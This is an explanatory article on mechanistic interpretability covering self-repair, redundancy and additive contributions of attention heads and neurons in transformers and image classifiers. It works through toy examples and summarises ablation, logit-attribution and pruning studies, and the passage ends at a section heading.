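# Redundancy, self-repair and additive voting among parallel mechanisms in neural networks

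## What does it mean for several components to produce one output together?

Self-repair in a neural network is a change in later computation that offsets part of the damage when a researcher removes one of the network's parts. The term doesn't imply that the network is trying to repair itself. Self-repair matters in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, because a standard way to estimate a part's importance is to remove it and measure how much worse the output gets. If other parts make up for some of the damage, the estimate is too low. Parts can also share the work on an output in other ways. They can add to the same answer without affecting one another, push against it, or be useful only in combination.

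Much of the evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary".

### How a transformer arrives at "Mary"

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position, and every later part of the model adds its output to the stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which is a small feed-forward network. An attention head moves information between positions. For instance, a head working at the end of the example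 sentence can read information from the position of "Mary" and write it into the stream at the end. An MLP layer reads the stream at a single position, transforms what it reads, and adds the result back at the same position.

If *z* is the stream, *a* the combined output of a layer's heads and *m* the output of its MLP layer, then layer *l* computes

*z*ₗ = *z*ₗ₋₁ + *a*ₗ + *m*ₗ

so the final stream is the original token vector plus everything that any head or MLP layer wrote along the way. The heads' share splits further. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that the usual description of attention, which stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, equals a sum in which each head has its own smaller matrix and adds its own vector. Heads in the same layer therefore run independently of each other.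 Heads in later layers do not, since they read a stream that already contains the earlier heads' output.

At the last position, the model rescales the final stream (normalisation) and multiplies it by a matrix to produce one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. For the example sentence, the useful number is the logit difference, or margin, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average margin of 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

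The margin has two advantages over the probability of "Mary". A component that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't change the margin. The margin is also close to additive, because each vector added to the stream changes it by a fixed amount, apart from the rescaling. Probabilities aren't additive in this way. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that a component adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, the margin can grow either because the logit for "Mary" rises or because the logit for "John" falls, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

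### Taking parts out and swapping them

A component is any part of the network that a researcher can remove or alter by itself, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers say carries out one behaviour of the network. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give a working definition of a circuit as a sparse set of components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. They add that the circuit researchers find depends on how they draw the graph and score the result.

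Ablation removes a component's normal contribution by replacing its output with zero, its average output, or its output on another input. Wang and colleagues chose averages because later components may rely on a component's typical output as a constant, and setting the output to zero also removes that constant.

Activation patching copies a component's output from a run on one input into a run on another and measures the change in the network's output. For instance, one can run the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", save one head's output, and insert it into the run on the original sentence. If the margin moves toward "John", the head carries information that distinguishes the two sentences. Patching leaves in place whatever the sentences have in common, which is the main reason Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it over blunter ways of removing a component's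 output.

### Four components and a margin of 4

A toy network with four components is enough to show how parts can combine. It skips the normalisation step, so contributions add exactly.

- A writes +3 to the margin: its output raises "Mary" relative to "John" by 3.
- D writes +2.
- N reads what A wrote and writes minus one third of it, which comes to −1.
- B writes 0 while A's output is in the stream and +1 when it is absent.

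N and B must be in later layers than A to read its output. With all components intact, the margin is 3 + 2 − 1 + 0 = 4, giving odds of about 55 to 1 for "Mary" over "John".

If we set A's output to zero, its 3 points disappear. N writes minus one third of A's output, so its −1 also becomes 0, and B now writes 1. The margin is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, so removing A's 3 points lowers the margin by only 1. The effect on probability is smaller still. If "Mary" and "John" were the only candidates, the probability of "Mary" would fall from 98.2% to 95.3%.

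| Removed | A writes | D writes | N writes | B writes | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 4 | – |
| A | – | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | −1 | – | 4 | 0 |
| D | 3 | – | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| N | 3 | 2 | – | 0 | 5 | −1 |
| A and B | – | 2 | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |
| A and N | – | 2 | – | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A and D | – | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

D's relation to the rest is **independent addition**. It writes 2 whether or not A is present, so removing it lowers the total by 2 in either case (from 4 to 2, or from 3 to 1). For a component like D, the removal experiment correctly measures its contribution.

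N is a case of **opposition**, since the margin rises to 5 without it. N acts as a counterweight because its output scales with A's. It cancels part of A's 3 points in the intact network, and removing A also removes that opposition. If N instead wrote a constant −1, it would be a second D with the sign reversed, and removing A would leave it unchanged. Wang and colleagues found two opposing heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of the name they attend to. They speculated that such heads hedge the model's predictions and so limit the penalty for confident mistakes.

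B is a **backup**. Removing it from the intact network changes nothing, so a researcher who tested components one at a time would rule it out. But when A is removed, B supplies a third of the toy network's remaining margin.

The toy network has no instance of **joint necessity**, so we add two components, E and F, that are useless without each other. E writes a signal that only F reads, and F writes +2 if the signal is present and 0 otherwise. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the relation with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron raises the score of "Prize" only when both words are present there. Wang and colleagues describe a real pair in GPT-2 small. One kind of head marks each token with the identity of the token before it, and induction heads use those marks to find where a repeated word occurred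 earlier.

Removing components one at a time overstates the combined effect of jointly necessary components and understates that of components that back each other up. Removing E or F alone lowers the margin by 2, which sums to 4, though the pair adds only 2. Removing A alone lowers the margin by 1 and removing B alone lowers it by 0, but removing both lowers it by 2. Patching has a matching asymmetry, which Heimersheim and Nanda explain with logic gates. If an output needs both of two components (an AND gate), inserting a bad value for either one into a good run breaks the output, so this test identifies both. Inserting a good value for either one into a bad run repairs nothing, because the other is still bad. If the output needs only one of the two (an OR gate), inserting one bad value breaks nothing, so that test identifies neither component, while inserting one good value repairs the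 output. They treat backups as roughly an OR gate, but note that backups in real models usually restore only part of what was lost, so the original component can still be detected.

### Duplicates, substitutes and spare room

Researchers use the word "redundant" for several of these situations, though they differ in important ways. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper on motor control, uses the word in its strict sense, in which redundant elements are interchangeable duplicates and none does anything that the others do not. In a network that adds its components' outputs, an exact duplicate does not make up for the loss of the original. A second copy of D would add another 2 points to the margin, and removing either copy would lower the margin by 2 points, although the network would still produce "Mary". The margin would hold up only if something later in the network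 responded to the loss. Wang and colleagues also think it unlikely that training would favour perfectly redundant parts, though parts can look redundant when a researcher tests them on one narrow kind of sentence.

Far more often, structurally distinct components are interchangeable under some conditions and have distinct roles under others. Biologists call this degeneracy (Whitacre and Bender, 2009, *Degeneracy*). GPT-2 small has a fair example in the Mary-and-John sentences. One kind of head attends from the second "John" to the first, while induction heads attend from the second "John" to the token just after the first. Both pass on the position of the earlier "John", which helps the model rule that name out. On text with longer repetitions, the induction heads have the separate role of predicting the token that came next the last time.

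Whole circuits can also substitute for one another. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran an automated search on five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and extracted 75 circuits for one copying task, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but connections found for one frequency range also helped on the others. In every model but the smallest, a core shared by most of the ranges recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Repeated searches within one range also produced different circuits, so some of the variety comes from the search procedure. The researchers did not test for specialisation at single token positions or inside components. Within those limits, a difference in connections is poor evidence that two circuits use different mechanisms.

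Unused capacity differs from a backup. Suppose a component U writes 0 to the margin on the example sentence, whatever else a researcher removes. In the intact toy network U looks like B, since both write 0 and removing either one alone leaves the margin unchanged. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same derivative of the output and the same single-removal effect, and differ only after the main components are gone. Pruning U does no harm on sentences of this kind, but pruning B does harm if A later fails. U may also be idle only on these sentences, since a head with no bearing on Mary and John may have a large effect on computer code.

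### What did A contribute?

Removing each component alone from the toy network reduces the margin by 1 for A, 0 for B, 2 for D and −1 for N. These reductions sum to 2, while the intact network's margin is 4.

The missing 2 points come from interactions. An interaction is the amount by which the effect of removing components together differs from the sum of their separate effects. For A and B the interaction is 2 − (1 + 0) = 1, and for A and N it is 1 − (1 − 1) = 1. Every other interaction in the toy network is zero, so the separate effects and the interactions add up to the full 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 points. This sum doesn't determine how much of the total belongs to A, because each of the two extra points belongs jointly to A and another component.

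One could credit A with its direct effect of 3, which is the amount it writes, or with its total effect of 1, which is how much the output falls when A is removed. The total effect depends on which other components are present. Removing A lowers the output by 2 if only one of B and N has already been removed, and by 3 if both have. All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things about A.

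In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that, for most prompts and layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters, the loss from removing a component was smaller than its direct contribution. They had expected the loss to be at least as large, because removing a component takes away what it wrote and may also damage later components that depend on it. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues removed the three heads that do most to write the correct name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, and the average margin on their sentences fell from 2.57 to 2.29. By that measure, the three heads together account for about 11% of the margin.

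## Can the components' contributions to the output be counted as votes?

Direct logit attribution measures how much each component adds to or subtracts from a token's score. On the toy network, it returns what each component writes: 3 for A, 2 for D, −1 for N and 0 for B. These numbers sum to the margin of 4, unlike the losses from single removals, so they are partly comparable to votes for and against "Mary". The numbers also add up for any given run of a real transformer, but a later component may cancel what an earlier one wrote, and the numbers leave out any effect a component had by changing what other components wrote.

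### From the residual stream to a tally

At the last position, the final stream is a sum:

*z* = *c*₀ + *c*₁ + … + *c*ₖ

Here *c*₀ is the starting vector at that position, and every other term is the output of one head or MLP layer. In GPT-2, the normalisation step subtracts the average of *z*'s entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation *σ*, and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The unembedding matrix, which produces the logits, has one vector *u* for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the dot product of its *u* with the normalised stream.

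Every step is linear except the division, because *σ* depends on the whole stream. Direct logit attribution gets around this by holding *σ* at the value it had in the run under study. Apart from a constant that belongs to no component, the logit of token *t* then splits into one dot product per component:

logit(*t*) = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ · *d*ₜ, where *d*ₜ = *γ* ⊙ *u*ₜ / *σ*

In this formula, *γ* is the list of learned weights, ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and each *c*ᵢ has had its own average subtracted. To get shares of the margin instead, we replace *u*ₜ with the vector for "Mary" minus the vector for "John".

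Suppose A writes (2, −2, 0), *σ* is 2, the learned weights are all 1, and the vectors for "Mary" and "John" are (3, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 5). A's share of the "Mary" logit is (2×3 − 2×1)/2 = 2, and its share of the "John" logit is (2×1 − 2×2)/2 = −1. A therefore contributes 3 to the margin, 2 by raising "Mary" and 1 by lowering "John".

Researchers can split the shares further. An MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons, and each neuron contributes a fixed vector multiplied by its activation. A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so its share splits into one part for each earlier token.

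### Why researchers prefer differences

A component can make a large contribution to the "Mary" logit without changing the margin or any probability, for example by adding 5 to every logit in the vocabulary. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, correct for this by subtracting the average token vector from *u*ₜ, so that a component is counted only for raising a token relative to the rest of the vocabulary.

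The choice also matters when researchers remove components and compare the damage with the tally. Removing components usually shrinks the final stream, so the model divides by a smaller *σ* and the logits grow. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) compared the drop in the target token's logit with the drop that the tally predicts. In GPT-2 the ratio was negative when measured in raw logits, as if removing the token's supporters had helped it. Oskin therefore measured damage by the target token's margin over its strongest competitor. In some models the two measures disagreed up to 45% of the time about whether a removal had helped or hurt. The margin cancels a constant shift in the logits, but it still doubles if every logit doubles.

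A margin also omits any contribution that raises both tokens' logits equally. In the Mary-and-John task, the model has to determine that the next word is a name and then which name it is. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) point out in *Summing Up the Facts* that subtracting the "John" logit from the "Mary" logit isolates the choice between names and leaves the first part of the task unexplained. They therefore measured each logit relative to the vocabulary average and examined many wrong answers as well as the right one.

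### How a model adds up a fact

Chughtai and colleagues studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" in Pythia-2.8b, a 2023 language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote 106 prompts covering 10 relations, such as the sport someone plays or the capital of a country, and kept only those where the right answer had one of the model's ten highest logits. For each prompt they also listed other facts about the subject, such as "Rome" for the Colosseum, and other possible answers to the relation, such as "Spain".

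Splitting each head's share by the token it came from, they sorted the heads into three kinds:

- **Subject heads** draw at least ten times as much of their contribution from the subject ("The Colosseum") as from the relation. They raise facts about the subject, whether or not the prompt asks for them. A head that raises "basketball" for Michael Jordan still does so when the prompt asks which country he is from.
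- **Relation heads** have the opposite ratio. They raise many countries for any prompt that asks for a country, and favour the right one little or not at all.
- **Mixed heads** draw on both.

The MLP layers at the last position behave much like relation heads, raising the logits of many possible answers at once. "Italy" gets the highest logit because all of these contributions raise it. Consistent with this account, "Albania" had the second-highest logit after the Colosseum prompt and "Rome" the third.

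The researchers call a computation additive if several components independently raise the right answer's score, the components have meaningfully different effects on the other tokens, and their sum favours the right answer even where single components don't. The second condition excludes plain duplicates. They give the example of a network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 point for an even number, another adds 1 point for a multiple of 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The number 12 scores 0.5, 8 scores −0.5 and 7 scores −1.5. The total is positive only for multiples of 6, although neither part can identify them alone.

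Across all prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These percentages exclude several components that pushed against the answer, so they don't show how large the opposing contributions were.

Chughtai and colleagues checked that the contributions mattered by cutting each group's direct path to the logits while letting later components read its output as before. They chose this over ordinary ablation because they expected self-repair to hide the damage. The table gives the percentage increase in the model's loss for five of the relations. The loss is higher when the model gives the right answer less probability.

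| Prompt ends with | Loss before | Subject heads cut | Relation heads cut | Mixed heads cut | MLP layers cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "plays the sport of" | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| "is in the country of" | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| "has the capital city of" | 1.41 | +67% | +206% | +91% | +223% |
| "is a professor at the university of" | 0.62 | +128% | +503% | +79% | +714% |
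| "has the primary macronutrient of" | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

Every cut raised the loss, which supports the claim that all four groups contribute. But the increases vary widely in size, which isn't apparent from the groups' fairly even shares of the logit. Subject heads hardly matter for sports, and relation heads hardly matter for nutrients. The sample is also small, with 6 to 15 subjects per relation, and the researchers note that their boundaries between kinds of head are somewhat arbitrary.

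### Arithmetic from many small rules

Counting contributions as votes also works well for arithmetic, where each vote comes from a single neuron. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues asked how language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They mainly studied Llama3-8B, a model from 2024, and found similar results in Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

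The researchers first used activation patching to find the components that matter. A few attention heads carry the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer there. When the researchers kept this circuit and replaced every other component's output with its average, it recovered 96% of the full model's performance, measured by the correct answer's logit relative to the highest logit. Within each of those later MLP layers, about 200 neurons (1.5% of the layer) were enough to answer correctly.

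Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when the result has a certain remainder or when the first number is even. An automatic test compared the prompts that activated each neuron most strongly with the prompts that fit a rule, and matched 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operator to at least one rule. Several rules support 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, though no single rule determines it.

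Two experiments tested whether the rules cause the answers. In one, Nikankin and colleagues silenced all the neurons that follow a given rule. On prompts to which the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. They attribute the remaining accuracy partly to other rules that still support the answer. The result is compatible with both independent addition and self-repair, because accuracy alone can't show whether the neurons following those other rules contributed more than before or the same amount. In the other experiment, they worked out from the prompt alone which rules should apply and silenced neurons following those rules. This reduced accuracy far more than silencing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 neurons per layer chosen this way brought accuracy close to zero at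 every stage of training they examined.

The model's mistakes also fit the vote picture. In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more neurons whose rules applied to the prompt, on average, but the neurons' summed contribution to the right answer's logit was lower. That difference is small and comes from one modest sample.

These results apply to models that treat a number like 226 as a single token, and the researchers defined the rules by looking for patterns that people recognise. Also, neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often write information for later neurons to use instead of raising any answer themselves, so a count of votes for "158" includes little or none of their contribution.

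### Contributions that a later component cancels

A component can also receive credit for a contribution that later components cancel. The residual stream has limited room, and Elhage and colleagues speculated that some components free up space by deleting what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of this in GELU-4L, a small 4-layer transformer.

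The researchers tracked one head's output through the network by measuring how much of its vector *b* remained in the residual stream *a* at each later point, using the ratio (*a* · *b*)/|*b*|². The ratio is 1 if all of *b* remains and 0 if none does. For L0H2, a head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer's attention heads ran, then fell to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the direction opposite to L0H2's output and together removed about 91% of it. When the researchers subtracted L0H2's output from the values those six heads read, most of the removal stopped, and the ratio after the layer was 0.91.

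Direct logit attribution gives L0H2 a contribution to the margin between the model's two most likely tokens, and gives the six later heads a contribution of the opposite sign. Across 30 samples of text, the two contributions were strongly negatively correlated (r = −0.70), and the later heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution on average. The sum is still correct, but it would be a mistake to count L0H2's contribution as a vote for some token and the later heads' contributions as votes against it.

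Janiak and colleagues then built prompts designed to expose the mistake. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". By the tally, L0H2 favours "bottom" over "top". But when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, its contribution to "bottom" stayed the same, so the head could not have been using the words about the cupboard. The contributions of four other high-scoring heads changed sharply, as expected, when their input was replaced.

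This example shows that a single prompt isn't enough to interpret a contribution, but it covers only one head in one very small model, so we can't infer from it how often erasure misleads researchers elsewhere. Janiak and colleagues recommend comparing prompts with different right answers and adding activation patching, which also captures effects through later components.

Larger models have a related problem. Chen and colleagues extended the tally backward through the network by dividing each component's credit among the earlier components that supplied its input. In GPT-2 small, their method recovered the main connections that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. But it also gave high credit to first-layer components on every prompt, including control prompts from which they had removed the repeated name. On those controls, the components in layers 2 to 6 known to matter for the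 task were credited 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the rate for first-layer components barely changed. Chen and colleagues compare these first-layer components to a bias term, a constant that the network adds whatever the input. As with L0H2, they could be detected by changing the input and checking whether their credit changed.

### Voters that read one another's output

In an election where people vote in secret, removing one voter changes the total by one vote. Removing a component can also change what later ones contribute, as removing A did in the toy network. Oskin measured the size of this effect in a model with the design of GPT-2 small. Removing the 4, 16 or 64 largest contributors to a prediction lowered the target logit by only 42%, 50% and 47% of the amount they had contributed. Oskin attributes the shortfall to the remaining components, which compute something different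 once the others have gone. (The change in *σ* can also restore part of a lost logit.)

Conversely, a large contributor may need input from components that contribute little themselves. Oskin kept only the eight highest contributors at a position, set every other neuron and attention channel there to zero, and let the eight recompute their outputs. The model still produced its original token in only 7% of cases. These eight were the strongest supporters in the tally, but most of what they wrote depended on lower-ranked components.

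Even the factual recall mechanisms, which come closest to independent voters, use one another's output in a larger model. In Pythia-6.9b, Chughtai and colleagues found a relation head that favoured the right sport for each athlete although it attended only to the words "plays the sport of". When they blocked information from the athlete's name from reaching those words, the head favoured the same set of sports for everyone. An earlier head had already moved the athlete's sport to those words. In the tally, this counts as the relation head's contribution because that head added it to the final sum.

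The tally can still be useful in practice. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, used it to make language models follow a system instruction ("answer in English") over a conflicting one from the user ("answer in French"). For each head, they added up the contributions to the answer's first word that came from each instruction. In heads where the user's instruction contributed more, they scaled up the vectors the head reads from the system instruction and scaled down those from the user's. In one test on Llama-3.1-70B, the share of answers that obeyed the system instruction rose from 4.9% to 92.0%. The tally was evidently good enough for choosing heads, but the gain doesn't confirm the individual scores, because changing a head's output also changes the input to every later component.

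### Equal votes, unequal probabilities

How much a contribution changes a probability depends on the starting point, and therefore on the order in which we count the components. Suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only candidates and start with equal scores, and two components each add 2 points for "Mary". The first one we count raises the probability of "Mary" from 50% to 88%, and the second raises it from 88% to 98%. Reversing the order swaps these gains. Both components have the same effect on the margin, and there is no fact about which of them raised the probability more.

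Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this property of softmax helps explain why models add up rough contributions. Raising the logits of a few wrong answers does little harm if the right answer's logit ends up much higher.

### How much of the network pushes against the answer?

If contributions are counted as votes, the predicted token typically wins by about 8 to 7. The abstract of *Through the Looking Glass* reports that across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token are a median of seven times "the mass carrying it". The body of Oskin's paper makes clear that this mass is the net, which is support minus opposition. It can't be the support alone, because opposition seven times the support would make the total negative. If the net is 1 and the opposition is 7, support is 8. In the model that Oskin studied most closely, the opposition is twenty times the net, so the result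 is about 21 to 20.

Oskin trained six of the 18 models and took the other 12, which have 124 million to 7 billion parameters, from other developers. None of the 18 is a Pythia model, because Pythia's attention and MLP layers run in parallel and the method assumes that they alternate. Each component is a single MLP neuron or one channel of an attention head, and the main model has 46,080 components in total.

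With so much cancellation, the number of components behind a prediction depends heavily on how we count them. In the main model, 53 components reach 90% of the net, but it takes 11,974 to reach 90% of all positive contributions and 23,971 to reach 90% of the total with signs ignored. Oskin argues for the count of 53, which makes sense only if we can set aside most of the later contributions as irrelevant to the choice of token. The remaining positive contributions would raise the running total to roughly 21 times the net before the negative ones brought it back down.

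Oskin justifies this by arguing that the opposition is background that any token would face, which is statistically plausible. Suppose 40,000 components each change a token's logit by 0.01, up or down at random. Support and opposition would each total about 200, and the net would typically be around 2 in either direction. The total opposition would be large even though no component played a role in rejecting that token.

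Oskin's formula subtracts the average token vector before counting votes, which removes any contribution that is equal for every token. "Common to all tokens" must therefore mean that each token faces a similar amount of opposition, from components that may be raising other tokens at the same time.

To test whether some of the opposition is specific to particular rival tokens, Oskin collected 100 pairs of text positions per model that share their last four tokens but lead to different confident predictions. In each pair, a token that wins in one context loses in the other. If models rejected the losing token with a dedicated mechanism, the net contribution to that token should turn negative where it loses. It stayed positive in at least 95% of pairs. The losing token kept 58–73% of its support, and lost because the winner's support was greater by a median of three to five logits. Removing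 eight of the components that supported the winner changed the prediction in 30–72% of pairs, depending on the model. Removing eight of the components that most opposed the losing token made it the prediction in 8–26% of pairs, and Oskin reports that the same removal would do this for any other token.

Removal experiments also support ranking components by signed contribution. In the main model, removing the 128 highest contributors changed nearly every prediction, while removing random components changed at most 5% of them. Removing the components with the largest contributions regardless of sign was less precise because it disturbed other tokens more for each point taken from the target.

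The evidence suggests that most of the opposition is not support for a rival answer, but it is weaker evidence that the background is neutral. Oskin found that about three quarters of what a layer adds to the stream is a fixed linear function of what it received, and interprets this as the routine work of carrying information between layers. Yet when Oskin filled a position with the output of this linear function alone, the model still produced its original token on about a quarter of predictions, so routine processing sometimes determines the answer. Oskin left those cases out when searching for small sets of components that could produce the answer, which is reasonable for that purpose.

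The ratio of seven also depends on how finely the network is divided into components. A head that contributes 3 points may consist of channels that contribute 10 and −7. It adds 7 to the opposing total if its channels are counted separately, and nothing if the head is counted as one component. The net is 3 either way. Because a finer division of the same network can raise both totals, comparing 8 with 7 doesn't measure how contested a prediction was the way an election result would.

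A diffuse background is also compatible with individual components that oppose particular tokens. The two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of the name they attend to are an example. They perform copy suppression, in which a head reduces the score of a word that appeared earlier in the text. Oskin's pairs test whether models reject one of two likely continuations, but such a head can lower the score of the right answer and still leave it in first place.

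## How much of a network can be removed before it fails?

Most trained networks keep working when researchers remove a single component, and some keep working without half their layers. These results are evidence of redundancy, but the figures are hard to compare because researchers choose components in different ways, test different abilities, and in some cases retrain the network after removing parts of it.

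### Units in image networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed units from three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 photographs, and a 50-layer convolutional network for the larger ImageNet dataset. They set units to zero in random order and measured how accuracy fell as they removed more. In the convolutional networks, each unit was a feature map, which responds to one pattern wherever it occurs in the image.

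How well a network tolerated the removal of units depended on what it had learned. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. As units were removed, these networks' accuracy on their training images fell much faster than that of networks trained on the true labels. The team also trained 200 networks of identical design on the unaltered CIFAR-10 dataset. The five that generalised best to new images tolerated removals better than the five that generalised worst. All 200 had the same number of units, so spare capacity alone doesn't explain the difference.

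A network can also tolerate the removal of units up to a point and then fail abruptly. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a memorising network could compensate by copying information into just enough other units to withstand losing that fraction. They trained networks on shuffled labels with dropout of 10, 20 or 30%. These networks lost little accuracy until the share of units removed passed the fraction used in training, and then lost it quickly. The result fits the copying explanation, though the researchers didn't look for the copies.

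### Losses that an average hides

Morcos and colleagues also asked whether units that respond mainly to one class of image matter more than others. They found almost no correlation between selectivity and importance in the digit network and a negative one (−0.43) in the CIFAR-10 network, and suggested that selective units might even be harmful.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that removing one unit can greatly reduce a network's accuracy on particular classes while barely changing its overall accuracy. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15, but overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%. The overall drop was small because a 23-point loss in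 one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

The bed unit wasn't unusual. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no removal changed overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Some of this is chance, since the worst of 365 changes will look large even if the removal affects no particular class. But removing random mixtures of units did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing real units, so chance doesn't explain all of it. The more selective units also tended to do more damage to their worst-hit class when removed, which reconciles the two studies.

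Zhou and colleagues then removed units in groups, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random groups had a negligible effect. A network can therefore be robust to random damage and still depend on a few units for a particular class.

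### Attention heads, singly and together

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, studied a transformer that translates English into French. Its encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, has 96 attention heads. They set one head's output to zero at a time, without retraining, and measured translation quality by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. The intact model scored 36.05. Only eight of the 96 removals changed the score significantly, and four of them raised it.

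Being able to remove each of the other 88 heads individually doesn't mean they can all be removed together. When Michel and colleagues removed heads from the whole model, starting with those estimated to be least important, quality held up until about 20% were gone and then dropped sharply. For BERT, a 2018 language model that they tested on judging whether one sentence follows from another, the limit was about 40%. Pruning only the encoder's heads did less damage, but with 20% of them left the score was around 30, a loss of about 6 points. If the effects of single removals added up, keeping 8% of the heads should have been enough to maintain the score.

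The losses from removing heads one at a time were also a poor guide to which heads to remove first. Michel and colleagues got better results by ranking heads by a derivative that estimates how much the model's loss would change if a head's output were reduced slightly.

Expendable heads seem to emerge during training. During the first two passes through the training data, a smaller translation model lost quality in proportion to the number of heads removed, so most heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass onward, the model kept 85–90% of its original score with up to 40% of its heads removed.

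Most attention layers in the translation model could run on a single head, but keeping only the best head in the last layer of encoder-decoder attention lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points. The decoder writes the translation and accesses the source sentence through this attention.

### Retraining can rebuild a lost function

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed far more, pruning 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian translation model with a loss of only 0.15 BLEU points. But they kept training the encoder while they pruned it. They multiplied each head's output by an adjustable gate and added a penalty for every open gate, so training closed the gates of some heads while adapting the weights of the rest.

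The heads with recognisable roles were removed last. Some attend to the neighbouring word, others link a verb to its subject or object, and one attends to the rarest words in the sentence. When few heads remained, some that had attended to neighbouring words also began to track grammatical relations. Voita and colleagues had frozen the decoder's weights to stop the decoder from taking over functions the encoder lost.

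The pruned model therefore differs from the original model with 38 heads simply removed. The experiment shows that ten encoder heads can be enough after further training, but not that the other 38 contributed nothing before pruning. The extra heads also helped during training. In experiments that pruned the decoder too, models trained from the start with the reduced number of heads scored up to half a BLEU point lower than models pruned to the same size.

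Retraining is probably one reason Voita and colleagues could remove so much more than Michel and colleagues, but the two studies also used different pruning methods, and their models differ in size, language pair and number of heads.

### Deleting and swapping layers

A transformer can lose a layer because the residual stream carries information past it. Without layer *l*, the next layer reads *z*ₗ₋₁ instead of *z*ₗ, and the two vectors are similar if layer *l* added little relative to what was already in the stream. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any one layer except the first barely affected a transformer's predictions. It also cites an earlier finding that image networks with residual connections tolerate the deletion of layers, unlike convolutional networks without them.

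In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions for changes that left the first layer in place, but deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic.

Swapping two neighbouring layers in the middle of the network did less harm than deleting one. Both layers still run after a swap, though each receives a somewhat unfamiliar input. If the middle layers did nothing, deleting one would do no more harm than swapping two, so the result suggests that they contribute something but do not depend closely on their exact order. Lad and colleagues caution that their results average over many tokens and may hide effects on particular kinds of token, the problem Zhou and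 colleagues found in image networks.

### Removing half the layers

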